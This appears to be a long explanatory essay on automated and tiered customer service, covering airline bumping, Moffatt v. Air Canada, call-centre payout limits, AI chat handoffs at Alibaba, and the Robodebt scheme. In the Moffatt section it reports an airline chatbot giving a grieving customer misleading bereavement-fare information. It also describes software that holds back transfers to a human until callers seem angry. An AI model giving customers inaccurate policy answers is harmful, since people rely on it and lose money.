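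Involuntary bumping was already falling at United when the airline introduced its $10,000 limit. Four days later, Munoz said that bumping had dropped 44 per cent year over year, and he credited more reliable operations. Any decline after April 2017 could partly be a continuation of this trend.

The airlines also made several changes at the same time that did not depend on what a gate agent may offer. Southwest, which carried more than 120 million customers a year, expected its denied boardings to fall by 80 per cent once it stopped overbooking. It had been considering the move for years, because fewer customers were missing their flights and a new reservation system would better predict how many would. United cut overbooking on small aircraft and on the last flights of the day.

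Weather and breakdowns cause more involuntary bumping than overbooking does. Kirby told the committee that roughly two-thirds of United's involuntary bumping had operational causes, chiefly weather that limited how much weight an aircraft could carry, or a switch to a smaller aircraft. The rate could therefore fall in a mild winter or rise because of a fleet problem without any change in policy.

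The number of volunteers can help separate some of these explanations. If larger offers made the difference, about as many people should miss their flights as before, but more of them should be volunteers. If airlines oversold fewer seats, the number of volunteers should fall too. United was already finding volunteers in 95.6 per cent of cases where too many people turned up for an overbooked flight, so larger offers could only help with the remaining 4.4 per cent. The official count also can't show how willing the volunteers were, because it includes passengers who take $1,500 after hearing that the alternative is to be bumped for less.

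Later reports are mixed. View from the Wing's undated page of posts, *involuntary denied boarding*, describes a Department of Transportation report in which Delta bumped nobody and American led the industry in denied boardings. American had promised in 2017 to put no upper limit on its offers. If that policy was still in force, it wasn't enough on its own to keep denied boardings down. The same page mentions a Delta passenger who received $5,000 for giving up his seat twice in one day, and a Frontier passenger who said the airline took her off a flight after boarding to make room for crew. She said she was threatened with arrest and missed a wedding.

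### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page on Air Canada's site that said the airline did not accept requests after travel was complete.

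Moffatt booked the flight at full price and, a few days later, a return. They also phoned Air Canada, and an employee said that the discounted fare would be about $380 each way (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline for part of the winter. In February they sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page. The employee also said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

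Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they had lost money by reasonably relying on it.

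Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often report his interpretation as the airline's own claim. The argument as he recorded it was broader, since it also covered human staff. If he had accepted it, customers could not have held the airline to anything they heard at a check-in desk either.

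Rivers rejected this argument because a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and Air Canada is responsible for all the information on that site, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

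He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, with taxes and charges added. Moffatt therefore received roughly what the chatbot had led them to expect. (The two ticket prices in the ruling add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used a total of $1,630.36, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.)

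### How far the ruling reaches

Business Law Today calls the case a useful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do, but notes that it isn't a court decision. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary named after the case, describes it as an incremental development because earlier law had dealt with automated tools that followed a fixed program. In a post of the same title to a discussion list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

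The ruling may not tell us much about modern AI in particular. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so Rivers did not know whether it generated its answers or retrieved text a person had written. He did not need to know, because his reasoning applies in both cases.

Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, without providing the relevant part. It offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the $380 that Moffatt had heard over the phone. A company that produced its terms might have a contractual defence. One that showed it had tested its chatbot carefully might defeat a negligence claim, and a prominent warning beside the chatbot's answer could make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on that answer.

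### Correcting a statement and changing a decision

Flight 3411 concerns whether the person speaking can change the outcome, and *Moffatt* concerns whether the company is bound by what its chatbot says. Solving one problem does little to solve the other. If Air Canada's chatbot had correctly said that the airline did not give bereavement discounts after travel, Moffatt would have had no claim, however harsh the policy seemed. The ruling protects customers from wrong information but doesn't give them access to anyone who can make an exception.

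The supervisor told Dao that he had to leave, and United's procedure did require that, so making United answer for what its staff said would not have helped him. He needed somebody who could offer the other passengers more, find a different route for the crew or let him stay.

The two remedies also put different pressures on a company. An airline that lets its agents spend more at the gate can expect to pay more volunteers. An airline that is liable for its chatbot's mistakes can reduce the risk by making the chatbot more accurate, or by limiting its answers and referring customers to a policy page. The second option would keep the airline out of the tribunal but leave customers with less help.

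Both problems can affect the same customer. The employee who answered Moffatt in February 2023 had seen the screenshot and agreed it was misleading. Air Canada says it offered a $200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. It is unclear from the ruling whether that employee could approve a refund. Either way, Moffatt had to wait another year for a decision from someone who could.

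## Call-centre agents who cannot grant the request

An Air Canada employee agreed that the chatbot's wording had misled Jake Moffatt but did not send him a refund. Many customer-service staff can pay out only a limited amount, so a caller who wants more has to ask for a manager. This looks wasteful, because the company pays two people to handle the same call.

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, argue that the arrangement can nevertheless make a company more profitable. The two marketing professors each began with a dispute of their own, Zhu with a large airline and Dukes with a bank, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020).

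### How a payout limit saves money

The two researchers interviewed call-centre managers and found that most of the organisations had at least two levels of agents. Level 1 agents take every call first and can offer only limited compensation. Level 2 agents, typically managers, can offer more. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a call centre in India that served a seller of language courses. Its Level 1 agents could send a replacement or look up an order but could not give refunds. They told anyone who insisted on a refund to ring the American headquarters during business hours.

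The company decides how much a Level 1 agent may pay a customer. The agent speaks to the customer and has to answer for a limit they did not set and cannot change. The customer can turn to a manager, who can change the outcome, but this takes time and patience, which Dukes and Zhu call the hassle cost.

Their model treats a complaint as a sequential search, rather like shopping around. At each level the customer can accept what is on offer or carry on at a further cost. In its simplest form, suppose that Level 1 offers R₁, Level 2 would pay R₂, and the customer values the hassle of getting there at h. The customer escalates if

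R₂ − R₁ > h.

The company chooses how much authority each level has. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), which summarises an earlier version, adds the condition that the company must honour legitimate complaints, so it can't refuse everybody. It can still make the full amount harder to get.

A company gains when its call-centre agents cannot grant a customer's request. Customers with minor complaints settle for the first offer because the extra money isn't worth another call, and some people with false claims give up. For example, a customer who has to bring a laptop to the shop to prove that it is defective cannot easily get a refund for one that works.

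Tiers are profitable only if the hassle is large enough to put people off. In the earlier version, companies also give Level 1 more authority when the product is expensive, presumably because customers with a lot of money at stake will escalate anyway. A company that needs its customers to stay for years has a reason to use fewer tiers and pay out more. The University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, reports that such a company would probably raise its prices to cover the cost. Competition also matters, because annoying customers costs a company more when they can easily leave.

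Dukes and Zhu also cite surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may find it harder to complain. If so, their model predicts that a company with tiered customer service would pay these groups less on average, even without a rule that treats them differently. Dukes and Zhu did not measure refunds by group.

The University of Minnesota's claim that customers' frustration is "by design" goes further than the evidence. The interviews show that tiers are common, and the mathematics shows how they can raise profits. The Minnesota Star Tribune notes that the researchers relied on anecdotes and published reports instead of measuring customer service across industries. Their work therefore cannot show how much a particular company saves when callers give up, or whether its managers set the limits for that purpose.

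### An invented example

Suppose a company owes each of 100 customers $60. If every customer speaks to an agent who can pay in full, and each call costs $10, the company spends $6,000 on payouts and $1,000 on calls.

It then adds a first tier, which costs $5 a call and whose agents can offer at most $20. Customers who escalate get the full $60, which is $40 more. The hassle of escalating is equivalent to losing between $0 and $80, spread evenly across the customers. For half of them it is below $40, so 50 escalate and 50 accept the $20.

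Payouts fall to $4,000. The company still spends $1,000 on calls, now for 100 cheap ones and 50 expensive ones, so all of the $2,000 saving comes from customers who settled for less than the company owed them. Customers as a whole lose more than the company gains, because those who escalate also face hassle worth an average of $20 each, or $1,000 in total.

Giving first-tier agents the authority to make a small offer costs the company less than giving them none. If they could offer nothing, 75 customers would escalate and the total cost would be $5,750.

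The saving would disappear if nobody's hassle exceeded $20, because all 100 customers would turn down the first offer and escalate. The company would then spend $7,500, more than it spent without tiers. The saving would also disappear if each of the 50 customers who settled later shopped elsewhere, costing the company $40 in future profit.

The example so far shows why a company might want an agent who can't say yes, but a machine can also refuse. Suppose a bot with the same $20 limit replaces the first tier at $0.50 a call.

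| First tier | Customers who escalate | Payouts | Cost of calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Human agent | 50 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Bot | 50 | $4,000 | $550 | $4,550 |
| Bot | 60 | $4,400 | $650 | $5,050 |
| Bot | 40 | $3,600 | $450 | $4,050 |

Using a bot for the first tier saves the company $450, but each additional customer who escalates to a manager costs it $50 ($40 in compensation and $10 for the call). Human agents are therefore cheaper only if the bot causes more than nine additional escalations. If fewer customers escalate because a machine's refusal seems more final or the route past it is more tiring, the company also saves on compensation and calls. Whether human agents save money depends on how customers respond to a machine's refusal, which experiments would have to test.

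### Bargaining through an agent

An agent without authority can also be hard to bargain with. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. A seller who knows this can hold out for more. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board cannot meet again for months, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller knows about the limit and hasn't made a similar commitment to a higher price.

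A caller may talk an agent with discretion into a larger refund but gains nothing by persuading one who can't give it. An agent who says "I think you're right, but the system won't let me" is bargaining very effectively for the company, perhaps without meaning to, and doesn't have to be tough or even disagree with the caller to do so.

An agent's inability to grant a request is a weaker commitment when a manager can grant it. Schelling points out that many commitments just move the negotiation to someone else, and that they hold only to the extent that this person is hard to reach. A manager at the end of a long phone queue is hard to reach, so the hassle that makes some customers give up in Dukes and Zhu's model also makes the agent's limit believable.

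If a house sale falls through, the seller still has the house. But a caller who wants a refund has usually already paid, so if the conversation fails, the company keeps the money. On Flight 3411, David Dao already had the seat, so the supervisor's lack of authority worked against the airline instead.

Schelling also mentions the familiar defence that conceding to one person would mean conceding to everyone else, and notes that it needs publicity to work. A refund on a private phone call sets no precedent that other customers can see unless the caller posts about it.

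### Formal and real authority

A manager with the right to approve a refund may not be the person who really decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and then picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If she fails, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, provided that he has found something out, which happens with probability e. His choice is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Finding out costs her g(E), so her expected payoff when she has formal authority is

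EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The middle term represents the cases in which she rubber-stamps his proposal. She could overrule him, but she knows less than he does and might choose something worse. Overloaded bosses and urgent decisions both shift real authority to the subordinate.

A call-centre manager with a long list of escalated cases may approve whatever the first agent's notes recommend. That agent then has some real authority without the formal right to grant anything. Another employee may have the right to approve a refund but know nothing about the case beyond the software's recommendation. The recruiting director's team in Lee and colleagues' study was in a similar position.

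Aghion and Tirole wrote about people with interests of their own, and a refund system has none, so the comparison with software is imperfect. But the people who set the system's thresholds do have interests, and they may gain real authority over thousands of cases that other staff formally decide.

Withholding authority also has a drawback in the model, because subordinates have more reason to gather information when nobody can overrule them. An agent who cannot act on what a caller says has less reason to ask what went wrong, so the company may learn less about its own mistakes. This drawback is probably small for ordinary refunds, because a written rule can settle routine decisions and Aghion and Tirole had non-routine ones in mind. It is greater for unusual cases, such as those of the customers in Lee and colleagues' study who went bankrupt after a disaster or a medical event.

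### Other reasons for tiers

Tiers of support can save money without wearing anyone down. A customer who has forgotten a password doesn't need a specialist, so it makes sense for somebody cheaper to help. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models this kind of system with BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs customer service for universities and colleges. A chatbot there costs a fixed amount to develop and can then handle virtually unlimited enquiries.

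It is difficult to tell from outside whether a tier reflects skill or hassle. The tier is at least partly about skill if the second agent knows more about the problem. But skill is a poor explanation if the second agent hears the same facts and grants a refund that the first was not allowed to give, which seems closer to what happens in the Indian call centre.

*Customer Service Operations* distinguishes a warm transfer, in which the agent accompanies the customer to the next channel, from a cold one, in which the agent sends the customer there alone. Cold transfers are more likely to make customers repeat themselves, but they free the first agent to take another call, so a company may prefer them just to save on wages.

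Consistency is another reason to limit what agents can grant. TechTarget, a trade publication, says that documented procedures at each tier lead agents to give the same answers. This can be fairer, because customers don't get more by shouting. Limits also reduce the damage from fraud, including fraud by staff.

A manager at Xbox support described in Customer Success Collective what happened when the managers there gave front-line agents more discretion. Hardware leaders worried about losing stock, the finance team about fraud, and business teams about inconsistent decisions. The managers started with pilots and expanded the change one scenario at a time. Agents could eventually offer a substitute product if a shortage had held up a case for too long. The manager writes that resolving refunds and cancellations faster often reduced repeat contacts and later costs. Limits on agents' authority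 can therefore cost a company more than they save, although the manager helped run the project and is not the most neutral judge of its success.

Some companies may also keep human agents because customers want to talk to a person, even one with no more power than the bot. Evidence from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gives this some support.

### Software that decides who reaches a person

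Dukes and Zhu (2019) wrote in *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* that chatbots were increasingly taking the Level 1 role. Some systems monitored the tone and pace of a caller's voice and transferred the call once the caller seemed angry enough to leave the company. "They will only transfer you when you are about to explode," Zhu told The Minnesota Star Tribune. He said he knew of such cases but did not say how common they were.

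This fits the hassle model, because the company spends its money on the customers it is most likely to lose. It fits the argument from consistency much less well, because two people with the same complaint could get different results if only one of them stayed polite. Here the software controls who reaches the person with the power to override, even if it never decides on a refund.

Waiting until customers are angry may also make them harder to help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which an AI system handled customer chats, and looks separately at different reasons for a person to take over.

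When the AI lacked the technical ability to finish a task, human workers could make up for it. These chats took longer, but customers' ratings and how often they tried again were statistically indistinguishable from those for chats that people handled throughout. When a monitoring algorithm called in a person because the customer was frustrated or sceptical, the chats were longer and the service was worse. Workers who stepped in before the algorithm called them could resolve problems and partly repair the customer's mood.

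Some of this difference may come from the cases, since people with the hardest problems are more likely to become angry. Still, the findings are evidence against using anger as the main test for a transfer. They also suggest that letting workers decide when to step in helps.

Customers gave the AI lower ratings even in chats where no person took over. The study attributes this mainly to differences in communication style, because the AI did not appear worse at resolving the problems. This is some evidence that customers value a human manner for its own sake, but it doesn't show that they would choose a friendly person who can't help over a machine that can.

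### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

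Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself faster. In July 2025 it announced it was cutting 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The Finance Sector Union objected that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant. If the union's account is right, the bank had replaced some of its cheaper calls with more expensive ones, and the added expense would be a cost of the bot in the invented example.

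Both companies decided they needed more people to answer customers, but adding people does not by itself change what they are allowed to grant. A customer who gets past Klarna's assistant may reach a human agent who has to apply the same rule. A legal right to reach a person would have the same weakness unless it also required that person to have some authority.

Two companies are too few to show what is happening to customer-service work in general. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They scored occupations from 0 to 100 on how much of the work AI could do, and compared the rise in each occupation's score with the change in its employment between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026.

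Total employment did not fall detectably in the occupations where AI's abilities had grown most, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for every extra 12 points the score had risen. Most of this decline came from office and administrative work, particularly customer service, and it was concentrated among young people without a college degree. Unemployment did not rise among young workers who had held such jobs, so employers may have been hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing staff. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the more exposed occupations.

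Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes. They found no similar pattern between 2017 and 2022, which makes a long-running trend a less likely explanation. But adjusting for how common remote work was in each occupation reduced the estimated decline by up to about half. Their score also measures what AI could do, whether or not an employer had adopted it.

The figures are what one would expect if bots were taking over first-tier work and leaving harder cases to experienced staff, but they are not direct evidence of this, because the gains among older graduates are for exposed occupations in general, not call centres specifically. The survey also does not show whether the remaining customer-service workers can approve more than their predecessors could.

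Forecasters expect much larger changes. The research firm Forrester predicts that AI will halve the customer-service workforce by 2030, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, also expects AI to take over a large percentage of these jobs.

Max Ball, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that some of the remaining jobs would be "brutally hard", because staff would deal with difficult cases and frustrated customers all day, without easy calls such as forgotten passwords in between. Ball himself once moved money between two banks, and the sending bank told him that the other had received it. When he tried to pay his taxes, the money was not in the account, and he had to pay a fine. An agent who takes a call like that needs to be able to trace the money and perhaps refund the fine. Without that authority, the agent would mostly be apologising to people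 a bot had already failed to help.

Ball expects other front-line staff to become "bot unblockers", who supervise a team of AI agents and make a decision when one gets stuck. They would have some power over the outcome but no contact with the customer. Very few companies employ such people yet, and Ball expects the number to grow for a couple of years and then shrink as the software learns from their answers.

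## The Robodebt scheme and the staff who fronted it

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it, and staff at Centrelink, the department's welfare agency, dealt with the people accused of owing money.

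A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, heard 115 witnesses and published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Holmes explains how the scheme worked in the overview, which is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The scheme used very simple software, and its central step was a division.

### Income averaging

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. The department's system compared these figures with the income people had declared and, if the two differed, the department told them to go online and explain. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period.

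Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. They report everything correctly. Their earnings for the year are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly across the year, giving A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while they were on benefits.

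A simplified example shows the size of the false debt. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The person was entitled to the full $500, but the imaginary income of $1,000 would have reduced that to $100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 over 13 fortnights. The department often added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the debt to $5,720.

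Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had told the tax office which six months the person had worked, because the system often used the employer's dates. But employers only had to give the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

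The software also made ordinary mistakes. It sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice.

### The checks that staff had done before

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had treated a difference as a reason for a compliance officer to look at the file.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
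| Cases | About 20,000 a year, chosen for large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
| First check | An officer read the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient had to explain the difference online |
| Missing pay details | The officer could require them from the employer | The recipient had to find them |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, unless the department received and accepted better information |

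At the old rate, 866,857 reviews would have taken about 43 years. The government expected the wider budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. Holmes found that the predicted savings depended on removing compliance officers from most cases. She also thought that the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

The department still needed staff to deal with recipients but tried to minimise that contact. The employees who set up the system deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and the department told compliance officers to send recipients back to the website. One former student told The Canberra Times that he had spent hours on the phone to Centrelink and that "no one would listen".

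An experienced compliance officer could understand averaging and see why it would fail for someone with irregular work, unlike the loan officer in Lee and colleagues' study, who could not tell why the software had refused a customer. But the compliance officer's doubts did not stop a debt. If the recipient sent nothing that the department accepted, the system used the averaged figure. Officers also struggled with the online platform, which the department had launched nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots.

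Ministers and senior officials adopted the rule, and software applied it. People received the result through letters, a website and Centrelink staff. Staff could help someone submit payslips, but only people far above them could change the method.

### What happened when staff objected

Staff raised concerns before the scheme began. In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also obtained advice that year from its own lawyers, who doubted that averaging was lawful.

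Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer working on the scheme, objected to it. The Robodebt Royal Commission's list of exhibits includes January 2016 emails about her concerns. A year later the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, sent staff a message about the online system, and Taylor wrote a reply titled "Respectful correction". In *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*, Bill Shorten, the minister who later oversaw the agency, quotes her as saying "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers".

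Budget targets gave managers a reason not to act on such warnings. Karen Harfield, then general manager for customer compliance, told the Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to Robodebt overhaul*, 2022). If officers had stopped to check each case, the targets would have been harder to reach.

Riotact (2023) published some of the anonymous accounts that other employees gave the Commission. One employee said they had "stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong", drank at lunch and, out of shame, let customers shout abuse at them. Another said that a colleague who called the idea illegal at an early meeting was not invited to later ones. Nobody can check these accounts independently, but they are consistent with what named witnesses said about warnings that had no effect.

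This was an accountability sink in Davies's sense, although complaints reached headquarters. Taylor could write to her superiors, and by the end of 2016 newspapers were publishing a lot of criticism. The link between complaints and decisions broke because the people who received the information didn't change the method. The Commission recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes, giving managers a process for responding to staff feedback, and having senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs.

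### Contesting one debt

Deanna Amato, a council employee in Melbourne, received a study allowance in 2012. The department later used averaging to calculate that she owed about $2,750, including the penalty. Its letters went to an old address, so she did not reply.

The department could expect most people to get an averaged debt by default once the system was running. It was writing to former recipients at whatever address it still had for them, and in its 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people had made contact.

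Amato discovered the debt in early 2019, when the government took her tax refund of about $1,700 to pay it. People in her position could ask Centrelink to reassess the debt and then seek an internal review. But to show that the figure was wrong, they needed to know what they had earned in particular fortnights several years earlier.

After those reviews, a recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Amato went to Victoria Legal Aid, which took her case to the Federal Court. After the case began, the department recalculated the debt from her actual earnings and found she owed $1.48.

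In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that the department had no proper basis for deciding that she owed the debt. That month the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

The department had already dropped the debt of Madeleine Masterton, another Legal Aid client who had sued. Settling or cancelling a disputed debt helped that person but made it harder to get a ruling that would help everyone else.

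### Why recipients had to prove they owed nothing

Normally the person who claims a debt has to show that it exists. The department had only shown that two sets of records differed, and the difference might have an innocent explanation. Compliance officers had previously looked for that explanation, using legal powers to obtain information from employers. Robodebt left this to recipients, who had no such powers, and treated a missing answer as confirming the debt.

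Some recipients had worked for businesses that no longer existed. Others didn't want to contact a former boss they had fallen out with, or reveal that they had been on welfare. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

People who did reply could also damage their own case. The first version of the letter asked them to go online to "confirm" their tax information. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, a welfare rights organisation told a Senate inquiry that this was confusing because the information was generally correct. The person in the example above had earned $26,000 that year, but the system would have treated their confirmation as permission to spread the money across fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

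The department could charge the penalty only if the recipient had failed to report a change in income. Averaging provides no evidence of that, so the department was assuming it as well.

### Why tribunal defeats did not end the scheme

The tribunal's first tier ruled against averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the department could not establish a debt by averaging and that the recipient did not have to disprove the debt.

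These rulings decided only the cases before the tribunal. The first tier did not publish them, so other recipients with the same kind of debt usually couldn't find out about them. The department could have appealed to the second tier, whose decisions are public, but it accepted its losses instead. Losing an appeal could have called all the other debts into question.

The Commission recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions on social security. An appeal can work for the person who brings it even if the people in charge learn nothing from it, or nothing they have to act on.

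The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in 2017, but this check also failed because of false information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the inquiry.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme affected 433,000 people and that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of just under $2,000 each. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia refers to more than 500,000 victims but does not explain the higher number.

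In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and promised refunds. It also agreed to pay $112 million in compensation to settle a class action, a sum that had to cover legal costs too. The Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered more about what officials knew, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

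Several people took their own lives, and families and journalists have linked those deaths to the scheme.

### The defences

The department told the Senate inquiry that it did not assume a difference between the records was a debt, and simply asked people to clarify it. This was a fair description of the first letter, but it left out what the system did when people failed to clarify the difference.

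Defenders of the scheme also said that averaging was nothing new. Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, still relies on this argument in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), which refers to a longstanding practice. The department had used averaging before, but usually after an officer had looked at the case. The scheme produced estimates automatically, and recipients may never have heard of them, which is very different from making an occasional estimate that the recipient agrees to.

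Morrison also says that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. This defence has some support, because the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. But in February 2015 Morrison had signed a document warning that the plan would need a change in the law. Whether he should have asked what had happened to that warning is a separate question from whether he was corrupt.

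Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell as secretary in 2017, defended her own role but called Robodebt "a failed policy" (The New Daily, 2024).

### What happened to officials and ministers

A public service inquiry reported in September 2024 that 12 officials had breached the code of conduct, according to SBS. The inquiry named only Campbell and Leon. It found that Campbell had allowed averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that it could produce inaccurate debts. Leon's 13 breaches included misrepresenting the department's legal position.

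The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* explains that in 2024 the agency declined to investigate them, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction. It later reconsidered and began an investigation in April 2025.

In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was Wilson, and the other was Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services, who had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because courts could not use some of their key admissions and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

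These findings concern only whether officials misled other officials, which is a narrower question than who was responsible for the debts. But they place the formal blame on officials far senior to the call centre staff, so Robodebt fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in that staff took daily abuse from customers.

According to guidance from Services Australia, the department's successor, Centrelink staff can now transfer callers to the compliance team if they ask whether an old debt was part of Robodebt. But a similar arrangement has appeared elsewhere in Australian government. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, has warned about a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The Centre says that the tool often underestimates their needs and that the assessors who use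 it are not allowed to correct the result.

### A housing score that workers could challenge

Letting staff correct a result may not be enough if managers discourage them from doing so. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a US county where software helps to decide who gets scarce housing. They interviewed four county workers, five people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They used comic strips to explain each part of the system and asked participants how they would have designed it.

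A county worker presses a button, and the software retrieves the applicant's government records. At the time of the study, the software predicted how likely the applicant was to be jailed, become a psychiatric inpatient or visit emergency rooms frequently in the next year if they stayed homeless. It then gave the applicant a score from 1 to 10, which determined their place on the housing waiting lists.

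Workers who thought a score was wrong could use an alternative based on a questionnaire or, in rare cases, ask for the person to be prioritised. One worker said of the alternative, "we're really not supposed to do that". The same worker had met a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored only three. Requesting priority for him took a lot of extra work. When a score qualified someone for nothing, the worker had to tell them, and "we're both helpless in that situation".

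The staff also knew little about how the software weighted the records. This worker said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

Robodebt treated silence as evidence of a debt, and this system could also count missing information against people, by treating a lack of recent records as evidence of lower risk. A person who stops going to the emergency room may be getting better, or may have moved into a tent and given up on hospitals. Another county worker thought such a drop-off could be a stronger sign of need than continued visits.

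The county had a reason to be careful with overrides. One participant said they had got housing through the questionnaire because "I'm a really good test taker", and moving one person up the list moves someone else down. The evidence of discouragement comes from four workers in a single outreach unit, so it can't show how common the discouragement was.

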